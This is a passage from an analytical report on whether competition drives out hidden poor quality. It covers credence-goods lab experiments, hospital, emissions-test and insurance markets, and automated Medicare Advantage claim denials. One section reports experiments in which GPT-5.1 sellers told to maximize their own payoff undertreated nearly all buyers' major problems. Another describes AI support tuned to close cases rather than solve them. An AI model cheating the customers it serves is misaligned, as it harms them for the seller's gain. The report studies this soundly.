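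An advertisement that told people about the chatbot would therefore send them to the cheap firms, where they would now know to insist. As more customers insist, the cheap firms' average cost and price rise. The careful firm would benefit only once more than three quarters of the cheap firms' customers knew to insist, because informed customers would then start to prefer it. No small company is likely to pay for a campaign of that size.

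All of this depends on buyers having an easy way around the flaw. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a hospital stay usually has none, so a rival insurer could win customers by exposing the refusals. But customers who can't check the accusation may doubt it, because the rival would gain from it even if it were false. They may also conclude that all insurers wrongly refuse claims.

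### An experiment with credence goods

The remedies so far mostly depend on buyers eventually finding out what they received. Buyers of credence goods may never find out, but in theory two rules could help. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, with Matthias Sutter, tested both in a 2011 laboratory experiment with 936 students.

Each group had four sellers and four buyers, who played for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had a minor or a major problem, with equal probability, and didn't know which. Solving it was worth 10. The seller could see the problem and chose either a treatment that cost 2 and solved only minor problems or one that cost 6 and solved both. Sellers posted a price for each treatment in advance. Buyers could stay out and receive 1.6.

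A seller could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a major problem (undertreatment), by giving the expensive one for a minor problem (overtreatment), or by charging for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one (overcharging). The experimenters varied four features of the market:

- Under liability, sellers had to solve the problem.
- Under verifiability, sellers could charge only for the treatment they had provided.
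- With reputation, buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before.
- With competition, buyers could choose among all four sellers instead of facing one at random.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade each type of market achieved.

| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
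| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability made by far the largest difference. In theory, verifiability should have worked equally well. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and the expensive one cost 6, so a seller that charged 3 and 7 would earn 1 either way and have no reason to choose the wrong treatment. The theory predicts that buyers will look for such prices and sellers will offer them. But when verifiability was the only feature present, sellers set equal margins only about 4% of the time. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which gave the seller a margin of 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one.

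Without either rule, competition lowered the average price paid from 7.08 to 5.35 and drew more buyers into the market, but did not make it more efficient. Sellers undertreated 73% of major problems with competition and 53% without it, though this difference was not statistically significant. Buyers earned an average of 1.21 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out of the market.

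Buyers in this experiment saw their earnings after every round, so they could tell at once when a seller had left a major problem unsolved. Even so, adding reputation to competition reduced undertreatment only to 64%. Low prices are a likely reason. The average accepted price for the expensive treatment in these markets was 6.33. At that price, a seller earned 0.33 by treating a major problem honestly and 4.33 by cheating. A buyer's repeat business would have to be worth a lot to make up for that difference. The players also knew when the game would end, and buyers couldn't see how a seller had treated others.

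The results are more encouraging for experience goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite an earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which reputation led sellers to provide better quality and competition improved it further. Higher quality was always better for the buyer in that setting, which is closer to broadband support than to insurance.

When none of the four features was present, 27% of sellers still gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. But honesty cost these sellers money, so market selection would work against them.

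The experiment also made liability look easier to enforce than it is, because the software removed the option to undertreat. In a real market, the victim has to notice the harm, complain and win. If wrongly refusing a claim saves an insurer 100, and one in fifty wrongly refused policyholders gets compensation, the insurer would have to pay more than 5,000 in each of those cases before paying valid claims became cheaper.

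### Language models as buyers and sellers

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran the same game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing every buyer and seller. They gave some sellers no stated goal and told others to maximize their own payoff, be fair to the buyer, or maximize the two players' total payoff. The table shows how often sellers undertreated major problems in competitive markets without liability or verifiability, next to the 2011 results for students.

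| Sellers | Buyers can't recognize sellers | Buyers can recognize sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% |

The instructions mattered far more than reputation did. The buyers also did little to discipline sellers. They entered the market once prices had fallen far enough, and paid little attention to whether those prices gave sellers a reason to cheat. They also tended to buy from the same seller. When the sellers had no stated goal, a seller with any customers had about three of the four buyers on average, compared with 1.5 among the students. Firms selling to buyers like these would grow by charging low prices.

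The evidence on how much buyers lost is less reliable. Letting buyers recognize sellers raised buyers' earnings when sellers had no stated goal, but lowered them when sellers maximized their own payoff. But in markets with anonymous, self-interested sellers, Erlei and Meub report a total income of about 15 per round, while the expected total is at most 12 if half the problems are major and sellers undertreat all of them. The random draw must have produced more minor problems than planned, which makes income a poor basis for comparing conditions. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and newer models may be more careful buyers.

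Honest sellers earned less in these simulations. In markets where buyers could recognize sellers, sellers instructed to maximize the total payoff lost about 1.1 per round, while self-interested sellers earned 1.6. But each market contained only one type of seller, so the types never competed for the same buyers.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* reports experiments in which human buyers drove out bad quality. Human sellers could let Claude 3.5 Sonnet set prices and choose treatments, and in one version they could also choose its goal. When buyers couldn't see the goal, 53% of them chose a self-interested AI seller in markets without liability or verifiability, probably because its prices were lower. When they could see it, only 11% did. The share choosing an AI that maximized the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%, and the market's income rose from 52% to 74% of its potential.

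This clearly shows competition rewarding honest sellers as soon as buyers can recognize them. But the conditions for disclosure were ideal, because the disclosed goal was a single sentence that anyone could understand and the researchers guaranteed that it was true. A broadband company can announce that its AI system puts customers first while tuning the system to close cases, and customers can't check. Sellers in the study also had a reason to prefer secrecy, because without liability or verifiability they earned most when all AI sellers were self-interested and buyers didn't know it.

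In a separate experiment, people faced only AI sellers that Claude ran with instructions to maximize the seller's payoff. Without any rule, 44% to 50% of buyers approached a seller, compared with 66% when the sellers were human. The markets with AI sellers achieved 37% to 38% of their potential income, compared with 61% for those with human sellers. Under liability, about 77% of buyers approached a seller and the markets achieved about 84% of their potential income, whether the sellers were AI or human.

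### A checklist

Five questions help predict whether buyers in a given market can drive out bad quality. Reputation can work only if the answer to each of the first four is yes. Liability can work even when those answers are no, provided that someone can prove the harm.

1. Do customers buy again? A firm risks little by cheating someone who would never have come back, unless that person warns others.
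2. Does the harm appear quickly, and can customers trace it to the seller? A dead connection passes this test, but a wrong answer about a warranty may not.
3. Does the person who suffers the harm choose the seller? An employer that buys health insurance for its staff sees the lower premium, while the employees face the refused claims.
4. Do rivals differ in ways that customers can see? Customers gain little by leaving if they can't tell which company is better.
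5. Is someone liable, and does the expected penalty exceed the saving? The expected penalty is the payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it, which is small if few victims complain.

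## What competition did to hidden quality in older markets

Economists have studied several older markets where part of the quality was hard to see and competition increased or varied from place to place. The most useful comparison comes from English hospitals, which the government made compete in two periods under different rules. Both times, economists judged the results by deaths among heart-attack patients.

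### Hospitals that competed on price

The English National Health Service (NHS) is tax-funded and free to patients. From 1991, its hospitals competed on price and quality for bulk contracts with local purchasers. Purchasers knew what a hospital charged and how long its patients waited, but they had little idea how many of its patients died. *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000) reports that data on deaths at individual hospitals were not public in any form until 1999.

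Heart-attack care was especially easy to neglect. Ambulances generally take heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital, so a hospital that treats them badly loses few of them to its rivals.

In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that more competition was associated with shorter waiting times but more heart-attack deaths. They concluded that hospitals in competitive areas had cut quality that nobody measured. In a 2003 working paper of the same name, they measured competition by the number of hospitals within a 30-minute drive. They also used changes in government policy, which promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. The gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest, and permanent differences between cities and the countryside would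 not explain that timing.

Over the whole period, the extra deaths in competitive areas outnumbered the lives saved there by better technology. The trade publication Hospital Healthcare puts the gain from technology at 7%.

Propper and colleagues acknowledge that overall quality could have risen even as heart-attack care got worse, if hospitals moved resources from emergencies to planned operations, where patients and purchasers had more choice. It is also unclear how much pressure hospitals were under. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, describe a near consensus that the 1990s market never gave hospitals strong financial reasons to change, and cite research in which prices were no lower where competition was stronger. Hospitals may have neglected heart-attack care mainly to shorten their waiting lists, and only partly to cut prices.

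### Hospitals that competed at fixed prices

In January 2006, all patients in England gained the right to choose where to have planned treatment, such as a hip replacement. By then, the government paid hospitals a fixed national price for each treatment, so a hospital could not win patients by charging less. Patients chose together with their family doctors. A government website listed each hospital's waiting times, infection rates and death rates, adjusted for how ill its patients were.

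Cooper and colleagues argue that the doctors acted as repeat customers. Few patients have the same operation twice, but a doctor learns how it went for many patients and can send the next one elsewhere.

Their study covers about 433,000 heart-attack patients treated between 2002 and 2008. It tests whether deaths within 30 days fell faster after mid-2006 in areas where more hospitals competed for planned operations. The measure of competition is

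competition = −ln(Σsᵢ²)

where sᵢ is hospital i's share of planned operations in the area. A single hospital scores 0, two equal hospitals score 0.69 and four score 1.39. After the reform, each additional unit of competition made the death rate fall faster by 0.14 percentage points per quarter. In an area with four equal hospitals instead of two, it therefore fell faster by 0.69 × 0.14 × 4, or about 0.39 points a year. The average death rate over the period was 13.8%. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the reform prevented about 300 heart-attack deaths a year.

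Areas with many hospitals are mostly urban, and urban death rates might have improved for other reasons. To test this, the researchers replaced hospital competition with competition among secondary schools, which is also stronger in cities, and the effect disappeared. A good hospital might also change the measured level of competition by drawing patients from its rivals, so they repeated the analysis using only the part of competition that depended on the distances between hospitals, since most hospital locations had changed little since 1948. The estimated effect more than doubled but was less precise.

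Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper studied the same reform in *Death by Market Power* (2013) and also found that competition saved lives. In *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, Gaynor, Propper and Seiler report that patients' choices changed after the reform and more heart-bypass patients survived. Whitehouse and Schiraldi, writing for Britain's competition authority, looked at falls, pressure ulcers, blood clots and urinary infections instead of deaths. They concluded that hospital mergers in areas with little competition could significantly increase these harms unless the mergers also brought clinical benefits.

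Critics think these studies overstate the benefits. According to a commentary from the Health Foundation, a British charity, the benefit is marginal at best. The commentary criticizes the researchers' reliance on routine hospital records, which required them to assume that the records identify heart attacks reliably and that statistical adjustments remove all differences in how ill the patients were. In 2011, Bevan and Skellern reviewed the evidence from both periods and doubted that it justified extending competition further.

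Cooper and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for each year, and only the improvement in 2007 was statistically significant. On three of their seven alternative measures of competition, deaths had been falling more slowly in competitive areas before the reform, so some of the later improvement may have been those areas catching up.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that competition for planned operations improved hospital management in general, and that heart-attack patients benefited as a result. But *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2021) found that public hospitals with more rivals provided worse care for two of these operations, hip and knee replacements, after the reform, and made patients wait longer for them.

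They suggest that the fixed prices were probably too low for these operations. If a hospital receives 10 for an operation that costs it 8, it makes 2 on each patient it attracts. If the operation costs 11, it loses 1 on each patient, and a reputation for excellent hip replacements adds to its losses. Research in the United States is consistent with this. Cooper and colleagues cite one study of patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, in which competition at fixed prices reduced heart-attack deaths in the 1990s. In another study, from California, competition increased deaths, and the researchers blamed Medicare for paying too little.

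### What changed between the two periods

The simplest explanation for the different results is that hospitals could compete on price in the 1990s but not after 2006. This fits the theory that a firm has a reason to protect hidden quality only if it earns a margin worth keeping. A fixed price above cost provides that margin.

But the people choosing hospitals also changed, as did the information they had. In the 1990s, an official negotiating a bulk contract could compare prices and waiting lists. After 2006, a family doctor could compare death rates, remember how earlier patients had fared, and send a single patient elsewhere without renegotiating anything. Because payment followed each patient, a hospital lost income when a patient went elsewhere.

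During the second period, the government also increased health spending sharply and gave successful hospitals more independence. These changes affected the whole country, so they do not invalidate comparisons between areas with more and less competition, but they make it hard to tell which change reversed the effect of competition. Together, the two periods are good evidence that competition can raise or lower hidden quality, but much weaker evidence that fixing prices is enough to protect it.

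### Customers who want the wrong result

New York also fixes the price of vehicle emissions tests, but competition there made their quality worse for the public. The state licenses private garages and other businesses to test cars, and sets the fee at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. The car's owner chooses the station and wants a pass, while other people breathe the exhaust.

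A station has a good reason to be lenient, because a loyal customer is worth far more than the test fee. Repairs and servicing on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost over $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of such bills as gross margin. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a station that had failed their car.

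Researchers analyzed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. About 93% of cars passed. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the neighborhood and the car's model, age and mileage. Each competitor therefore led stations to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first competitor had about three times this effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth.

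The number of nearby stations did not change in a controlled way, so stations with more competitors nearby might have tested cleaner cars. A difference in the rules for older and newer cars provides a better test. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that return to normal only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators still reset, while newer cars could pass with no more than one, which made them harder to pass fraudulently. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.25 points for the older cars and by almost nothing for the newer ones. Cleaner cars at stations with more competitors would not easily explain this difference.

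Bennett and colleagues also looked at stations that test only one organization's vehicles, such as a police department's, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations fell by about 0.8 points per neighbor, so the stations did not become more lenient when they had more neighbors. The fall suggests that organizations' vehicles differ between crowded and quiet areas, which makes these stations an imperfect comparison group.

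Competition was probably not the main cause of cheating. Earlier studies in New York, California and Mexico estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed the older tailpipe test passed fraudulently. With cheating that common, many stations without close competitors presumably cheated too.

The company that issues a bond usually pays for its credit rating, while investors rely on the rating to judge whether the company will repay them. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, which challenged the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. They found that in industries and years where Fitch had a larger market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were worse at predicting which companies would default.

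This result is less secure than the one for emissions tests. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) accounted for lasting differences between industries and found no relationship between Fitch's market share and ratings.

In both markets, customers knew what they were buying. An issuer knows whether it got a high rating, and a car owner knows whether the car passed. Giving these customers better information would not help, and might make matters worse by showing them which agency or garage was most lenient.

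### Supermarket shelves and restaurant kitchens

Competition has a much better record when customers can see the quality themselves. A shopper who finds no milk on the shelf can go to another store the same day. *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (Matsa, 2011) measured how often stores ran out of products, using records the US government collects to calculate consumer prices. Competition from Walmart reduced shortages at large supermarket chains by about a third.

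Stores that lose shoppers to Walmart might run out of stock less often because they sell less, but they would normally order less too. The finding may not apply to other businesses. Bennett and colleagues cite research that linked competition to larger inventories at car dealers, but also studies of factories and retailers that found the opposite.

Customers can't easily judge a restaurant's hygiene because they rarely enter the kitchen, and food poisoning can appear too late for them to tell which meal caused it. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their health inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California before and after the change and found that inspection scores rose, customers began to favor cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for foodborne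 illness fell by 20%.

For years this was a leading example of how disclosure can make firms improve. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reexamined it with more years of hospital data and separate records of reported illnesses. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before the grades appeared. Illness fell as the outbreak faded, and it fell in the same way in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. The earlier evidence therefore does not show that the grades prevented illness.

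Higher inspection scores cannot replace that evidence, because a score is a proxy. It rises when a restaurant cleans its kitchen, but also when the restaurant learns what inspectors look for, or when an inspector hesitates to give a bad grade that everyone will see in the window.

### From older markets to AI

| Market | Who chose | What the chooser could see | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, 1990s | Public purchasers | Prices and waiting times, but not deaths | Shorter waits, more heart-attack deaths |
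| Hospitals, after 2006 | Patients and family doctors | Some results, at a fixed price | Fewer heart-attack deaths, worse hip and knee replacements |
| Emissions tests | Car owners | Whether the car passed | More polluting cars passed |
| Credit ratings | Bond issuers | The rating | Higher and less accurate ratings, though this is disputed |
| Supermarkets | Shoppers | Empty shelves | Fewer shortages |
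| Restaurants | Diners | A hygiene grade, from 1998 | Higher scores, but no reliable evidence of less illness |

Competition mostly improved what the chooser could see and wanted. The hip and knee replacements are the clearest exception, probably because hospitals lost money on the patients they attracted. The effect on other aspects of quality depended on whether they were tied to something the chooser rewarded. Heart-attack care may have benefited from better management after 2006, but in the 1990s it seems to have needed the same resources as efforts to shorten waiting lists.

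Whether this applies to an AI system depends first on who chooses it. A company that sells support software to a broadband provider competes for the executive who signs the contract, not for the customer with a broken router. If the executive judges systems by how many cases they close, a system that hands difficult cases to staff looks worse than its rivals, much as a strict emissions testing station looks worse to the owner of a polluting car. More competition among vendors could then lower the quality of support. The comparison is weaker where customers can easily leave, because the broadband provider loses revenue when they do, whereas the owner of a polluting car hardly notices the harm it causes.

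A customer choosing between broadband companies is somewhat like a supermarket shopper, except that the shopper can notice empty shelves on every visit, while the customer may not need support for a year. An employer choosing health insurance is more like the hospital purchasers of the 1990s, because it can compare prices far more easily than it can compare how insurers treat sick employees.

The studies are weaker evidence about market selection, because they mostly show how existing firms behaved under competition rather than which firms grew. The emissions testing evidence comes closest to showing selection, since strict stations lost customers. New stations also responded to each competitor about four times as strongly as established ones, and 40% of new stations closed within a year. Establishing selection would require knowing whether the strict stations were the ones that closed.

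The size of the effects may not carry over to AI systems either. A lenient testing station needs mechanics who are willing to cheat, and a hospital that neglects heart-attack care has to overcome resistance from its own doctors. A company can use a single setting to make its AI system stop working sooner on every case, so the same competitive pressure might lower quality faster. The company could also reverse the change as fast if customers began to leave.

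Researchers could detect the harm in these older markets because someone had recorded the outcomes for another purpose. Hospitals record deaths, and New York stored the result of every emissions test. For AI support, the most detailed records are usually the company's own counts of closed cases. A comparable study would need an independent record of whether each problem was solved, such as network data showing when a customer's connection came back.

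## Automated insurance claims

Health insurers leave better records than AI support departments because patients can appeal refusals and government auditors sometimes review them. The fullest records come from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's Medicare program. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a set amount per member, so they keep whatever they do not spend on care.

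Much of the dispute about automation concerns post-acute care, the nursing or rehabilitation that follows a hospital stay. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, while 30 days of home visits cost about $1,907. Insurers negotiate their own prices, but an insurer might save nearly $13,000 by moving a patient from a facility to home care. The patient may never learn whether more time in the facility would have helped them walk again.

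### From a request to a refusal

Suppose a hospital wants to move a woman with a broken hip to a skilled nursing facility. Most Medicare Advantage plans require prior authorization for this, meaning the insurer decides beforehand whether to pay. The hospital sends her records to the insurer or its contractor. Software may approve the request at once or set it aside for a nurse or doctor, who compares the records with Medicare's coverage rules. Once she is in the facility, the insurer follows her progress and can end its payments by sending a notice.

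She can appeal either decision. If the insurer upholds its refusal to admit her, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer that works for the government. She can then appeal to a hearings office, an appeals council and finally a federal judge.

Insurers can also refuse to pay after treatment. Cigna's PxDx system compares each test on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and sends mismatches to a doctor, who can reject them in batches. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software rather than AI, that it speeds up payment, and that it does not deny anyone care because the patient has already had the test.

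### A forecast and a target

The best-known tool in post-acute care is nH Predict, which belongs to naviHealth, a contractor that reviews requests for several insurers. Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in 2020. The tool compares a patient with past patients to project how many days of care the patient will need. In one case from June 2019, it projected 16.6 days based on "similar patients". According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day.

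Such a projection can be right on average but wrong for many patients. If five similar patients need 9, 12, 15, 19 and 28 days of care, the average is 16.6 days. An insurer that stops paying after 17 days would cut off two of them too early, one by 11 days.

STAT, a health news site, reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep stays within 1% of the projection, which is about four hours for a projection of 16.6 days. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room for judgment. If it applied to an average, they could let one patient stay longer only by ending another's coverage sooner. Either way, staff would be credited for matching the projection, a proxy for the care patients need, whether or not the patients recovered. If the software were later trained on these stays, its projections would look more accurate than they were, because staff had enforced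 them.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and much about the tool is still in dispute.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| nH Predict projects days of care from similar patients | Documented in a naviHealth record that the Senate subcommittee obtained |
| Staff had to stay within 1% of the projection | Reported by journalists |
| nH Predict replaced doctors' decisions | Alleged in a lawsuit; UnitedHealth denies it and no court has decided |
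| 90% of the tool's denials are wrong | Alleged in the same lawsuit |
| UnitedHealthcare's denials of post-acute care rose sharply from 2019 to 2022 | Documented in the company's own data |
| UnitedHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals | Accepted by a court in a dispute about documents |

### The defense that clinicians decide

The three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, told the subcommittee that their software can only approve requests and that a person makes every final denial. This may well be true, but software can raise the number of denials even if a person makes each one.

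In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and left others for staff to review. According to an internal committee's minutes, reviews became faster and there was "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The committee heard that denials rose because reviewers were finding evidence against the requests that the original review had missed. The extra denials may therefore have been correct, but the test suggests that software can affect the result by selecting which requests people examine and which parts of the record they see. CVS also developed a program that directed attention to requests with "a significant probability to be denied".

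In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal. The group's stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. An insurer could also use such predictions to approve requests from patients likely to appeal and deny those from other patients. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found only discussions of the idea and no evidence that UnitedHealthcare used predictions this way.

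People can produce the same result without software. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat the most seriously ill of these patients, rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022. During this rise, after October 2021, a senior medical director gave training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals and taught reviewers how to explain denials. The subcommittee could not establish how much Humana used automation.

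### Denials by insurer and year

The subcommittee's majority staff obtained figures the insurers had never published. The table shows the share of prior authorization requests that each insurer initially denied.

| Insurer and type of care | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
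| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana, inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| Humana, long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS, inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS, long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

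UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing requests rose ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests for the company. Three details make this weaker evidence against nH Predict than it appears.

UnitedHealthcare's rate had already tripled in 2020, before the company moved this work to naviHealth in 2021. However, the company says it began using nH Predict in July 2019.

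Its denials also rose where it apparently did not use the tool. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a judge accepted evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals. Multiplying the rates in the table by the number of requests gives about 52,000 more denials in 2022 than in 2019, and about 40% of those additional denials were for these two kinds of hospital. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it came from a company declaration written in the present tense. A company presentation from January 2022 described staff using nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement", but UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that this was a mistake.

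The third difficulty is that Humana had used naviHealth as a contractor since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing was lower in 2022 than in 2019. Insurers with the same contractor can therefore have very different denial rates, presumably because they give it different instructions or different work. Humana's rate later rose, reaching 13.5% in June 2024, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal.

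Price's equation, which separates changes in market share from changes inside firms, gives a rough estimate of how much selection there was. The three insurers' average denial rate for skilled nursing, weighted by number of requests, rose from 7.4% in 2019 to 14.4% in 2022. Changes inside the insurers, almost all at UnitedHealthcare, account for 6.0 of the 6.9 points. Changes in their shares of requests account for the other 0.9, mostly because CVS had a high denial rate and its share grew. The 0.9 points probably overstate selection. CVS's post-acute requests grew by 57.5% while its membership grew by about 40%, so part of its larger share came from reviewing more cases per member.

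### The "90% error rate"

Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because patients who appeal win about 90% of the time. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. With so few appeals, the true error rate could be almost any percentage.

Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and v the share of appeals that succeed. If every appeal reaches the right answer, a × v of all denials were certainly wrong and a × (1 − v) were certainly right. Nobody knows about the rest, so the true error rate lies between

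a × v and 1 − a × (1 − v)

With the lawsuit's figures, the range is 0.18% to 99.98%.

Patients appeal more often than the lawsuit suggests, at least when insurers deny prior authorization. KFF, a health research organization, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers denied 7.7% of requests in whole or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes June 2024 data on post-acute care that the health department's inspector general collected from 19 insurers.

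| Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit's figures | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

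The lower limits also depend on the assumption that a successful appeal proves the first decision wrong. The insurers' association AHIP objects that many denials result from missing or incorrect paperwork, so a patient may win simply because the doctor sent better records. KFF suggests another reason patients may win. An insurer's official quality rating suffers if it upholds a denial and the independent reviewer then overrules it, so the insurer might give in to almost everyone who appeals, whatever the merits.

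This could help explain why UnitedHealth, according to Healthcare Dive, reversed 99.7% of the skilled nursing denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth received 42% of the skilled nursing appeals, which implies that the other insurers together reversed about 92% of theirs.

Finding the true error rate requires checking denials that nobody appealed. The inspector general did this in a 2022 audit of a sample of denials from 2019. The audit found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, insurers would have wrongly denied 84,812 requests in 2019.

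The 13% error rate is near the bottom of the range consistent with the appeals data. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. If the appeals were decided correctly, more than 6% of all denials were wrong and overturned, and the remaining 7 points came from denials that nobody appealed, about 8% of which were wrong. Patients and doctors seem to appeal mainly when they have a strong case, so the success rate of appeals is a very poor estimate of the overall error rate.

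The audit covered all kinds of care and predates most of the rise at UnitedHealthcare, so it does not give an error rate for nH Predict. If successful appeals mean the denials were wrong, the minimum error rate for skilled nursing in June 2024 was above 13%. The inspector general's newer reports do not establish the error rate either, because the investigators lacked the data to judge whether individual denials were appropriate.

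Denying care can be profitable for an insurer even if patients win most appeals, because few patients appeal. Of every 100 skilled nursing denials in June 2024, patients appealed 18 and won 17. If the other 83 patients all went home with nursing visits, and the insurer saved $12,743 on each, it saved about $1.06 million. An insurer that loses an appeal mostly just pays for care it already owed, so appeals alone do little to deter wrong denials. AI tools that help patients write appeals could change this by raising the share who appeal.

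### Whether patients did worse

Insurers argue that post-acute care is often wasteful, and there is good evidence that patients can manage with less of it. *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (Roy, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) compared hospital patients in Medicare Advantage with those in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly and rarely requires prior authorization.

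Different people choose Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare, so a simple comparison of the two would mislead. Roy and colleagues used the rapid growth of Medicare Advantage to reduce this problem. They looked for patients with private plans in 2021 who resembled people in traditional Medicare in 2015 and had probably switched because private plans had become more widely available. They then compared how results changed between 2015 and 2021 for this group and for similar patients who stayed in traditional Medicare.

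| Outcome | Estimated effect of Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|
| Patients who entered a skilled nursing facility | +0.8 percentage points |
| Length of stay there | −6.3 days |
| Return to the hospital within 100 days | −1.5 percentage points |
| Death within 100 days | −0.3 percentage points |
| Nursing facility patients who became more independent | +2.7 percentage points |

On these measures, shorter stays did not harm patients on average and may have helped them. This is the strongest evidence against treating every lost day of care as lost quality. A member who recovered just as well in fewer days and paid a lower premium would be better off.

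The average can still hide serious harm to patients whose care ended too early. The study compares whole insurance programs, which also differ in their doctors and in how they coordinate care, so it can't isolate the effect of denials or of nH Predict. It leaves out patients who first went to a rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospital, where insurers deny requests most often. It ends in 2021, before UnitedHealthcare's denial rates reached their highest recorded level. The two groups differed in income and race after matching, although the analysis adjusted for this.

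Delay can do harm even when the patient eventually gets the care. In June 2024, an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. The patient usually spends this time in the hospital, where the risk of infection is higher, and occupies a bed that the hospital can't use for anyone else.

### Whether insurers that denied more grew

No study appears to have isolated the effect of denials on an insurer's growth. Such a study would have to track insurers' denials and membership for years and separate the effect of denials from the effects of premiums, benefits and doctor networks. Denial rates by type of care were not public until the Senate report, which covers only three companies and four years.

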